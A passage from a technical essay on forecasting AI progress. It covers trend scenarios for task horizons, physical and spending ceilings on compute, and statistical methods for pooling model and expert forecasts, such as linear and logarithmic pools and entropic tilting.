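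How much those probabilities matter depends on how far away the milestone is. The next table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. In the slowdown the pace halves in January 2028, and in the acceleration each doubling takes 10% less time.

| Scenario | Horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) | Horizon of 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | April 2028 | February 2029 |
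| Continuation | October 2028 | September 2030 |
| Slowdown | June 2029 | June 2033 |

The choice of weights can move the expected date of a one-year horizon by at most 14 months. It can move the expected date of a 100-year horizon by more than four years, and METR's past measurements give little guidance on which weights to use.

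## Physical and economic ceilings

A ceiling limits the total gain, because physics, budgets or the supply of chips allow no more, whereas a slowdown changes the growth rate from some date onwards. Suppose the forecaster in the running example thinks that price-performance can improve by at most another 2 OOM, or 100×. Over 20 years, the fitted trend of 0.14 ± 0.02 OOM a year implies a gain of 2.8 ± 0.4 OOM. A rollout stays below 2 OOM only if its rate is under 0.10 OOM a year, which is two standard errors below the fitted rate, so about 98% of rollouts exceed the ceiling.

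### Truncation, censoring and saturation

Truncation discards every draw that passes the ceiling and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Censoring keeps all the draws, but a rollout that reaches the ceiling stays there. Saturation slows growth on the way, for example by letting the rate shrink in proportion to the room that remains:

dG/dt = b × (1 − G/L), which gives G(t) = L × (1 − e^(−bt/L))

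where G is the gain so far in OOM, L the ceiling and b the fitted rate. The table shows the median result of each treatment.

| Treatment | Growth next year | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 38% | 25× | 631× |
| Truncation | 24% | 8.8× | 77× |
| Censoring | 38% | 25× | 100× |
| Saturation | 37% | 10× | 32× |

Truncation keeps only the slowest 2% of draws, so it lowers growth in every year, including the next one, even though the trend would take 14 years to reach the ceiling. The result also depends on how long the simulation runs. Extending it to 30 years cuts next year's growth to 16%, although nothing about chips has changed. Truncation makes sense when the forecaster knows that the discarded values are false, as when Epoch AI's 2023 model excluded training requirements that developers had already met, but a rate of 0.14 can be correct even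 if it can't last for 20 years.

Censoring, which replaces any value above the ceiling with the ceiling itself, is the better default because it leaves near-term growth unchanged. However, a fixed ceiling creates false precision. The 90% range after 20 years runs from about 140× to 2,900× without a ceiling, but a ceiling of 100× reduces it to exactly 100×.

The saturation formula slows growth from the start, so the median is still far below the ceiling after 20 years. Replacing G/L with (G/L)⁴ delays the slowdown and gives 22× after ten years and 86× after twenty. Data rarely help in choosing between the two formulas, because the slowdown hasn't begun. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Biological Anchors used logistic curves, a common form of saturation, for hardware, spending and algorithms.

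A forecaster who isn't sure where the ceiling is can draw it separately in each rollout:

G(t) = min(b·t, L), with L drawn from its own distribution

With a ceiling of 2 ± 0.5 OOM, the median gain after 20 years is 97×, almost the same as before, but the 90% range widens to 15×–490×. The ceiling also binds sooner, in 13% of rollouts after ten years, compared with about 0.1% when it is fixed at 2 OOM.

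### The energy cost of an operation

Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at k_B·T·ln 2, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Real chips use far more, partly because transistors operating close to this limit would make too many errors.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient CMOS chips, the kind in nearly all of today's computers, could become. (They give the Landauer minimum as 4 × 10^−21 joules, which leaves out the ln 2, but they add one or two orders of magnitude for reliability anyway.) Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

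energy per operation = Q·N + C·ℓ·N·V²

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules |
| N, transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads |
| ℓ, average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The low end of N assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, and the high end allows for control circuitry. The model samples evenly on a logarithmic scale and gives a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues also added random correlations between some inputs, because they thought assuming independence would make the estimate overconfident.

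"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit arithmetic. Energy use should rise with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14. Nvidia's H100 chip manages 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives a range of 50 to 1,000×, but that covers only about one standard deviation on either side of the central estimate. A 90% range would run from about 15× to 2,900×.

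Price-performance could improve by more than the 2.3 OOM ceiling on energy efficiency, because chips could also get cheaper. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free and electricity prices stayed flat, computing would be 11 times cheaper with no gain in efficiency. Multiplying this by the maximum efficiency gain of 207× gives a limit of about 2,300×, or 3.4 OOM. The fitted trend would reach that limit 24 years after 2023, plus or minus five years given the uncertainty of 0.7 OOM.

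The estimate also excludes several ways around the limit because it assumes digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible computing would recover much of that energy but would require a substantial redesign. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates the remaining gain at about 2 orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, about 6 if chips approach Landauer's limit, and more with reversible computing.

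Ho and colleagues calculate that, at the median efficiency limit, a year-long training run using as much energy as the whole world did in 2021 could perform about 10^35 operations, several billion times as many as GPT-4's training run. If training compute grew 5× a year from GPT-4's release in 2023, it would reach this ceiling in only 14 years.

### How fast a single chip can get

Much of the improvement in GPUs has come from shrinking transistors, which can't get smaller than an atom. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* builds this limit into a forecast, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Two features, transistor size and the number of cores, explained almost all the progress. The model extends both trends but stops (censors) each one at an uncertain limit. Each of its 1,000 simulations draws a minimum transistor size, with a median of 1.5 nanometres and almost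 no chance of going below 0.7, and a minimum number of transistors per core.

The median simulation reaches the size limit in 2030 and the core limit in 2033. Performance levels off at 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, measured with 32-bit numbers and without tensor cores. Epoch AI converts this to between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP per dollar, but those figures match the total FLOP one chip would perform in three years, before dividing by its price. Dividing by a price of $30,000 a chip would put the limit at around 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

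The H100 already reaches about 2 × 10^18 on the same three-year basis with 16-bit numbers, so developers have largely avoided this ceiling by changing the number format. The model also leaves out stacked (3D) chips and any alternative to field-effect transistors. Its ceiling applies to the speed of a single chip, and a developer can buy more chips. *Predicting GPU performance* states in its discussion that the original aim was to forecast performance per dollar, but prices were too hard to estimate.

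### Spending limits from past megaprojects

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long developers could afford the growth in computation that OpenAI had just reported. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. This estimate mistakenly treats one tenfold increase every 0.97 years as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting the error gives 1.05 to 1.28 years and makes the dates below less than half a year earlier.

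Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and assumed that a company could spend up to $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. He assumed the US government could spend up to 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. The trend would reach the company limit in about four years and the government limit in five or six. If specialised hardware made computation 1,000 times cheaper, the trend might last ten years. Epoch AI later derived its reversion dates from this argument.

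The trend did end within ten years, but not because anyone ran out of money. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) dates its end to around 2018, when OpenAI published it and the largest experiment cost about 1/2,000 of Carey's limit for a company. Carey had called the limits upper bounds and warned that growth could stop sooner. Lohn and Musser were also right in *AI and Compute* (2022) that the trend's rate could not last, but training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year.

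Ajeya Cotra's spending limit for Biological Anchors combined company finances with the same kind of precedent. According to Hadshar, Cotra noted that leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, were worth about ten times that, and could perhaps borrow half their value. A whole AI project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run. From this, Cotra estimated that a company would be willing to spend $100 billion on one run by 2040. Spending would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP and then grow with that economy at 3% a year.

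The 1% figure is only loosely based on history. Carey cites the Manhattan Project as an example of the United States spending 1% of annual GDP, but the underlying source compares three years of costs with one year's GDP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that annual spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA during the Apollo programme. Cotra started from about 0.5% for four years and chose a higher figure, reasoning that AI would be worth more. Railway investment peaked at about 6% of the American economy in the 1880s, according to an estimate that Understanding AI (2025) cites.

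### The limits against spending through 2026

The cost of today's largest training runs is mostly private, but public figures allow a rough upper estimate. Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected a full cost of $20,000 per H100 equivalent in 2026, so the site would cost about $30 billion. If the chips last five years, a 100-day run on all of them uses up about $1.6 billion of that cost. The next table shows how long the cost of a run would take to reach different shares of mid-2025 GDP if that cost grew 3.5× a year.

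| Precedent | Share of US GDP | Amount | Years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $120 billion | 3.4 |
| NASA, peak of Apollo | 0.8% | $240 billion | 4.0 |
| Cotra's and Carey's limit | 1% | $300 billion | 4.2 |
| Railways, 1880s | 6% | $1.8 trillion | 5.6 |

The highest limit is 15 times the lowest, but growth would reach it only about two years later. When a quantity grows this fast, a forecaster doesn't need a precise ceiling to estimate when growth must slow. The growth rate matters more, and earlier forecasts underestimated it. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimated that a run would cost $233 billion, 1% of American GDP in 2021, by 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. Cotra assumed that spending would double only every two years after 2025, which gives a date in the early 2040s. At the current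 growth rate, a run would cost that much around 2031.

The 1% limit is reached sooner, in 2028, if the forecaster counts the full purchase price of the data centre instead of only the cost of using it for 100 days. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) falls in between and extrapolates to a leading machine that costs $200 billion in 2030. Cotra's and Carey's caps are of little use unless the forecaster specifies whether they apply to renting the machine or buying it.

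No single training run has cost close to 1% of GDP, but the industry's capital spending has exceeded that share. Understanding AI calculated that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle equaled 0.82% of American GDP in 2024 and 1.28% in the second quarter of 2025. The first four of these companies plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026), or 2.4% of GDP at its mid-2025 level. Amazon's planned $220 billion is 11 times Carey's limit for a company. This spending also covers serving customers and things other than AI, so it doesn't refute a cap on one training run, but it shows that the economy can devote far more to computing than the megaproject comparison suggested.

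By contrast, AI 2027's forecast, which extended recent growth, put total spending on AI data centres at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure looks about right. Finance may still become the limit. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the AI boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow.

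The opposite error, underestimating spending growth, was much larger. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024 and that cost to double every 8.4 years afterward, partly because they thought spending growth could not last many more years. Their forecast implies about $300 million in 2050, less than a fifth of the rough figure for 2026.

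Capping compute spending at a fixed share of GDP is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms make computing more valuable and so raise the share of GDP spent on it. If AI also speeds up economic growth, the dollar value of the cap rises faster too.

A spending cap delays only milestones that would be reached after it takes effect. If spending grows at the current rate until it reaches 1% of GDP in 2031 and then stops growing, effective compute grows by 5 orders of magnitude (OOM) before the cap and by 0.65 OOM a year afterwards. A milestone that requires 4 OOM more effective compute isn't affected, while one that requires 8 OOM more takes 8.9 years instead of 6.7. A forecaster who has already lowered the growth rate because money will run out should not also add the cap, because that would count the same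 constraint twice.

### Chips, power and construction

Chip supply sets a firmer limit than comparisons with the Manhattan Project do. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, while training compute grows 5× a year. If all the extra training compute came from using more chips at once, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power would double every year. AI 2027 forecast that the equivalent of 40 million H100s would exist by the end of 2026, with about 4% of them in the largest data centre. A training run that started with that share and doubled it every year would need more than the world's entire supply in less than five years.

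No developer will get every AI chip in the world, so chip supply should start to limit training runs before one would need them all. Longer training runs and lower-precision number formats can delay that limit, but only for a while. Producing more chips would delay it for longer, although AI 2027 already assumed that production would grow by 1.65× a year and performance per unit of chip area by 1.35×.

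Power and construction are more visible limits over the next few years. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and sites of that size take about two years to build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates to a power requirement of 9 gigawatts for the leading machine of 2030. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would reach 6 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by then, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months if Hyperion holds the record. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because another site could overtake Hyperion and a developer can train across several sites. It is still more useful for forecasting 2027 than any limit based on a share of GDP, because it comes from construction that has already begun.

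A state-led effort would also have difficulty exceeding these limits. Epoch AI estimates that a national project spending $244 billion a year for three years could train a model using 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, but only about two years ahead of the existing trend.

### Which ceilings carry information

Even a certain limit has no effect on a forecast if the trend would reach it too late to matter. If chips have six orders of magnitude of room before Landauer's limit, the fitted trend would take 43 years to use it up. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised Biological Anchors for depending on Moore's law continuing. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI now seems likely to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down, so that assumption ended up mattering little. The limit on chip supply does affect forecasts, because it is perhaps five years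 away, it rests on quantities that analysts can count, and no developer can use more chips than exist.

Other ceilings mostly reflect what the forecaster could think of at the time. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the gains Cotra expected from hardware over about 20 years: 3× from better transistors, 6× from specialised designs, and 2× from each of three economic changes. These multiply to 144×, while the assumed doubling time of 2.5 years gives 256×. Cotra attributed the difference to technologies that nobody could yet specify. Capping the gain at 144× would have meant treating the list as complete. Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, none above 5 orders of magnitude, had even less support. Forethought now puts the possible gain in training efficiency at 9 to 15 orders of magnitude.

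Chip forecasters have often predicted the end of progress too early. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* repeats a joke that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. Some of them were partly right, since clock speeds did stop rising, but designers found other ways to make chips faster. Ho and colleagues add that some published limits can't be checked later. A 2005 estimate of the most that existing technology could achieve had no uncertainty range, so they could not tell whether later chips contradicted it.

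The simulation should include the possibility that progress gets past the ceiling. Suppose the forecaster with a ceiling of 2 ± 0.5 OOM sees a 20% chance that some new technology will make the ceiling irrelevant and let the old trend continue. The median gain after 20 years then rises only from 97× to about 130×, but the top of the 90% range rises from 490× to about 1,200×.

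## Pooling a model's distribution with an expert's

Pooling averages the trend's distribution with the expert's without changing either one, whereas a ceiling or a wider margin changes the trend's distribution. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the many rules for pooling. The two that matter most here are the linear pool and the logarithmic pool.

### Averaging densities or quantiles

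If p₁ is the trend's density, p₂ the expert's and w the weight on the trend, the linear pool is

p(b) = w·p₁(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(b)

and the logarithmic pool is

p(b) ∝ p₁(b)^w × p₂(b)^(1 − w)

rescaled so that it totals 1. The linear pool is the same kind of mixture that forecasters use for scenarios, such as Epoch AI's weighted reversion dates, with the trend and the expert as the two scenarios.

With equal weights, the linear pool of 0.14 ± 0.02 and 0.10 ± 0.03 has a mean of 0.120 OOM a year. Its variance is the average of the two variances plus a term for the disagreement:

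(0.02² + 0.03²)/2 + (0.14 − 0.10)²/4 = 0.00105

That is a standard deviation of 0.032. The logarithmic pool of two normal distributions is also normal, and its precision is the average of their precisions, (2,500 + 1,111)/2 = 1,806. Its mean is 0.128 and its standard deviation is 0.024. The Bayesian posterior has the same mean, but Bayes' rule adds the precisions instead of averaging them, so the posterior's standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2.

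The logarithmic pool is narrower than the linear pool because it multiplies the trend's and the expert's densities, so a rate must be plausible under both to get much density. The linear pool adds the densities, so being plausible under one is enough. For example, a rate of 0.05 is quite possible under the expert's distribution but almost impossible under the trend's, and the linear pool's density there is more than 20 times the logarithmic pool's.

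Quantile averaging is simpler than either. The forecaster averages the two 5th percentiles, the two medians, the two 95th percentiles and so on. For normal distributions, this amounts to averaging the means and the standard deviations.

| Method | OOM a year | Gain after 10 years (95% range) | Result if the trend were 0.25 ± 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.120 ± 0.032 | 17× (3.2 to 55) | 0.175 ± 0.079 |
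| Quantile average | 0.120 ± 0.025 | 16× (5.1 to 49) | 0.175 ± 0.025 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.128 ± 0.024 | 19× (6.5 to 55) | 0.204 ± 0.024 |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 19× (8.9 to 40) | 0.204 ± 0.017 |

Only the linear pool widens as the model's distribution and the expert's move further apart. When the fitted trend is 0.25, the linear pool has one peak near 0.10, another near 0.25 and little probability in between. The logarithmic pool centres on 0.204, as the Bayesian posterior does, although both the model's distribution and the expert's give that rate little probability.

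The result of quantile averaging also depends on whether the forecaster averages rates or halving times. In the running example, the slow end of the 95% range is a halving time of 4.2 years if the forecaster averages rates and 5.1 years if they average halving times. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same answer either way.

The evidence conflicts on whether quantile averages are too narrow. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, compared ways of combining experts' judgments in 49 studies that included questions with known answers. A statistical test rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, and the equally weighted linear pool in only two. But Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, found that quantile averages beat linear pools in a long-running survey of economists'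 forecasts of American growth and inflation. This held whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

The two results are compatible if the two groups of experts differ. Only 26% of the 530 experts in Cooke's data passed the same accuracy test individually, and a quantile average is about as wide as their typical range, however far apart the ranges are. Professional forecasters who follow the same economic statistics probably disagree less. The choice of pooling method matters little for a trend at 0.14 and an expert at 0.10, but if the two were at 0.25 and 0.10, a margin of ±0.025 would be hard to defend.

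### New data and vetoes

Suppose that after pooling, the forecaster receives an independent new estimate of 0.20 ± 0.03. With the logarithmic pool, the forecaster gets 0.155 ± 0.019 whether they update the pooled distribution on this estimate or update the trend's and the expert's distributions separately and then pool them. Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property, which is called external Bayesianity.

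The order of pooling and updating does matter for the linear pool. If the forecaster updates the trend's and the expert's distributions before pooling them, each still gets half the weight. If the forecaster pools first, Bayes' rule also updates the weights, as it does for a mixture prior, and the trend's weight rises from 50% to 83%. Some forecasters would count this in the linear pool's favour because, unlike a logarithmic pool with fixed weights, it gives more weight to the source that predicted better.

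A more practical problem with the logarithmic pool is that it gives zero probability to any value that either distribution rules out. Suppose the expert states a triangular distribution from 0.05 to 0.15, the shape that METR used for its inputs. The trend gives a 31% chance of a rate above 0.15. The linear pool halves this to 15%, but the logarithmic pool reduces it to zero, because it multiplies the two densities and the expert's is zero there. An expert who chose the end points casually would therefore rule out almost a third of the trend's distribution. Anyone who uses a logarithmic pool should ask for distributions with tails.

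### Why linear pools spread out

The linear average of two well-calibrated forecasts is too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan proved this in general in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), extending Stephen Hora's earlier results and their own.

The proof uses the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome falls. If a forecast is calibrated, outcomes land at its 10th percentile as often as at its 50th or 90th, so over many forecasts the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a variance of 1/12. An outcome's percentile in a linear pool is the weighted average of its percentiles in the component forecasts, and averaging reduces the variance unless those percentiles are perfectly correlated. If two forecasters' percentiles have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the variance for an equally weighted pool falls to three-quarters of 1/12. Outcomes then land near the middle of the pool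 too often, so its intervals are too wide.

Quantile averaging reduces the linear pool's excess variance but doesn't always remove it. In an example with three equally good forecasters, *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an average variance of 4.17 for the linear pool and 3.5 for the quantile average. Both methods produce the same central forecast, whose actual squared error is 2.83, so the linear pool's variance is 47% too large and the quantile average's is 24% too large.

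This also complicates the usual advice to seek out people who disagree. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that diversity tends to improve the centre of a combined forecast but make its distribution less sharp.

The extra width helps if the components are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan think this explains why linear pools have worked well in practice. In the running example, the disagreement between trend and expert makes the pool's standard deviation 1.27 times what the two margins alone would give. That is less than the widening factor of 1.8 from physical measurements, so if both margins were too narrow by as much as physicists' error bars, the linear pool would still be too narrow.

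Relying on one error to cancel another is unsatisfying, and adjusted pools avoid it. A spread-adjusted pool rescales each component before averaging, and a beta-transformed pool reshapes the average. A forecaster has to fit these adjustments to past forecasts and outcomes, which people forecasting AI mostly lack.

Gneiting and Ranjan also note that the ideal is to combine the information behind the forecasts instead of the forecasts themselves. This is often impossible because companies keep data secret or experts can't say where their intuitions came from. But a chip expert may well be able to explain why price-performance growth should slow to 0.10, and that explanation could be more useful than any average of the forecasts.

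### The geometric mean of odds

Many forecasts concern a single event, such as whether transformative AI arrives by 2050. For an event with two outcomes, the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^(1 − w)

If one forecaster says 10% and another 1%, the odds are 1:9 and 1:99. Their geometric mean is about 1:30, or a probability of 3.2%, while the average of the probabilities is 5.5%.

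The main argument for averaging odds is that it gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If the second forecaster had said one in a million, the average probability would fall only slightly, to 5%, while the pooled odds would fall to about 1 in 3,000. This matters because a forecaster with inside knowledge may have good reasons for such a low number.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, partly because the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

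The same problem appears in the running example. The trend gives a 31% chance that the rate exceeds 0.15, and the expert gives 5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 13%, but the logarithmic pool of the two full distributions gives 17%. A forecaster who pools odds should therefore decide in advance which question to pool.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also objects that one unreliable source can have an unlimited effect on an average of log odds, because log odds have no bounds. A reader replied with an example in which one source distorts the average of probabilities instead. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and one puts it at 1 in 10, the average probability is about 1%, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

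Another reader simulated experts who each looked at the same evolving evidence at a different, random time. Averaging their log odds did better because the experts who looked last knew the most and tended to give the most extreme probabilities. The reader added that the best method depends on the setting.

Neither average is right when the sources have independent evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that lowers their probability to 25%, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 10%, lower than either forecast.

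The choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool depends on what the two distributions represent. A linear pool directly expresses the belief that either the trend will continue or the expert's slowdown will happen. A logarithmic pool makes more sense if both distributions are imperfect estimates of the same rate and each already accounts for most of the evidence.

### Two pools of AI timelines

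Epoch AI used both methods in a literature review of AI timeline forecasts available by late 2022. It divided the forecasts into explicit models and overall judgments. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts in each group by how much they trusted each one, and Epoch AI averaged their weights.

| Forecast | Average weight | Range of staff weights | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Models* | | | |
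| Biological Anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
| Phase transitions in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| Count of past AI insights | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |
| **Linear pool** | | | **27%** |
| *Judgments* | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 60% |
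| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.40 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2022 update | 0.17 | 0.05 to 0.47 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 40% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | | | **57%** |

The pooled models gave a median date of 2089 and the pooled judgments gave 2045. Epoch AI chose a linear pool for the models because each starts from different assumptions. This method multiplies each model's forecast by the probability that its assumptions hold, then adds the results. For the judgments, each of which already took many considerations into account, Epoch AI used the geometric mean of odds.

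The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that exactly one of the five models is right. Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model was to be essentially accurate, then rescaled the answers to total 1. Rescaling removes the possibility that all five models are wrong, and leaves the staff no way to say what they would expect in that case.

The choice of weights affects the pooled result much more for the models than for the judgments. Applying each staff member's weights to the models' published probabilities gives 16% to 41% by 2050. By 2100 the range is 33% to 69%, so whether the median falls in this century depends on whose weights are used. Almost all of this spread comes from differences in how much the staff trusted Biological Anchors. For the judgments, the range is only 54% to 59% by 2050, because the forecasts with the most weight were already close together.

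Epoch AI reports that the combined timelines are even more sensitive to the pooling method than to the weights, but this isn't true of the probabilities in the table. A linear average of the models' published figures gives 29% by 2050 (Epoch AI's 27% comes from curves it fitted to them), and the geometric mean of odds gives 24%. By 2100 both methods give 51%. The median date is more sensitive to the method because the pooled probability rises by only about half a percentage point a year in the second half of the century, so a change of five points moves the median by nearly a decade.

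Switching pooling methods matters even less when forecasters agree. Atkinson re-pooled the individual forecasts of Samotsvety's members using fitted curves and the geometric mean of odds, and found results close to the team's own aggregate, with a median of 2043.

Epoch AI did not combine its two pools. Weighting them equally gives 42% by 2050 with a linear pool and 41% with the geometric mean of odds. The two pools are far from independent, because Cotra's work appears in both and the other judges had probably read some of the models.

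### Weights without a track record

Forecasters usually estimate the weights in a linear pool from past forecasts and outcomes, and sometimes set them to one half, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). A long-range AI forecast has no such history, so equal weights are a reasonable default, though their effect differs between pools.

In the linear pool, equal weights put the mean halfway between the trend's mean and the expert's, regardless of their margins of error. In the logarithmic pool, equal weights put the mean where the Bayesian posterior mean would be, so an overconfident expert gets as much extra influence on it as under Bayes' rule.

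Kárný observes in *Optimized Geometric Pooling of Probabilities for Information Fusion and Forgetting* that people mostly choose the weights in a logarithmic pool by rules of thumb and interpret them as relative trust. Kárný proposes deriving the weights from the principle of minimum relative entropy, which favours changing existing distributions as little as possible.

A more direct approach, used in Roger Cooke's "classical model", is to test the experts on questions from their field whose answers the organisers already know. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that the true answers would fit the stated percentiles at least as badly as they did if those percentiles were right. A separate informativeness score rewards narrow ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores,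 except that experts whose accuracy score falls below a chosen threshold get no weight.

The online appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021) describes nine experts on economic growth who each answered 11 test questions and were weighted by their scores. Three scored below the threshold of 0.05 and got no weight. The weights of the other six ranged from 3% to 30%. The organisers rejected the threshold that would have maximised the combined score because it would have given one expert all the weight, making the result depend too much on a single person.

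The main benefit of performance weighting for this panel was a considerably narrower forecast. It raised the informativeness score from 0.27 under equal weights to 0.46, and halving that score roughly doubles the width of a 90% range. The accuracy score rose from 0.37 to 0.49, a difference treated as unimportant in the appendix.

The test could also work for the chip expert, with questions about, for example, the prices and speeds of past chips that the expert hasn't looked up. A forecaster can test the fitted trend in a similar way by refitting it to the data available in some past year and checking its intervals against what followed. Neither test shows whether the expert or the trend will be right about the next twenty years, but both can reveal intervals that are far too narrow.

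Raising the trend's weight from 25% to 75% moves the median ten-year gain from 13× to 22× in the linear pool and from 15× to 22× in the logarithmic pool. Both shifts are small compared with the spread within each pool.

### Reweighting simulated paths

A timeline model may produce thousands of rollouts in which spending, chip prices and algorithms move together, while the expert has a view only on chip prices. Replacing the chip-price input with a pooled distribution would lose the connections between chip prices and the other inputs. The forecaster can instead keep every rollout and change its weight.

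Entropic tilting does this for an expert's mean. It looks for the distribution that has the required mean and otherwise departs as little as possible from the model's. The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as two distributions become easier to tell apart. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) gives the solution, which for a single growth rate is

p_new(b) = k·e^(τb)·p(b)

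where k makes the total 1 and τ is the only value that produces the required mean. With simulated draws, the forecaster gives draw i a weight proportional to e^(τbᵢ) and adjusts τ numerically until the weighted average is right. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (2020) credits earlier work with noticing that simulation makes this easy, because averages over the draws replace difficult integrals.

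To move the trend's mean from 0.14 to 0.10, τ has to be −0.04/0.02² = −100. A draw at 0.10 then counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much as a draw at 0.14. The number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative is

effective draws = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

For a normal distribution, the effective number of draws is about N·e^(−(shift/s)²). The shift here is two standard deviations, so 10,000 draws have an effective number of 10,000 × e⁻⁴ = 183. The roughly 230 draws below 0.10 carry half the total weight, and any estimate of a rare outcome would rest on a handful of them. Moving the mean to 0.12 instead leaves about 3,700 effective draws. A low effective number is a useful warning that the expert's view lies where the model has produced few futures.

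Tilting can't produce futures that the model never generated. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) describes the method as changing the shape of a density while preserving its support, the set of possible values. The lowest of 10,000 draws from the trend would typically be around 0.06. If an expert expected a mean of 0.05, no set of weights on those draws could produce it.

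A tilted distribution also keeps the model's margin unless the forecaster adds a constraint on the spread. Tilting to the expert's mean gives 0.10 ± 0.02, although the expert said ±0.03. Widening a distribution by reweighting is harder than narrowing it because the model has few draws in its tails. For normal distributions, the variance of the weights becomes infinite once the new standard deviation is at least √2 times the old one. Going from 0.02 to 0.03 is a factor of 1.5, just past that limit, so even a very large simulation could give erratic results.

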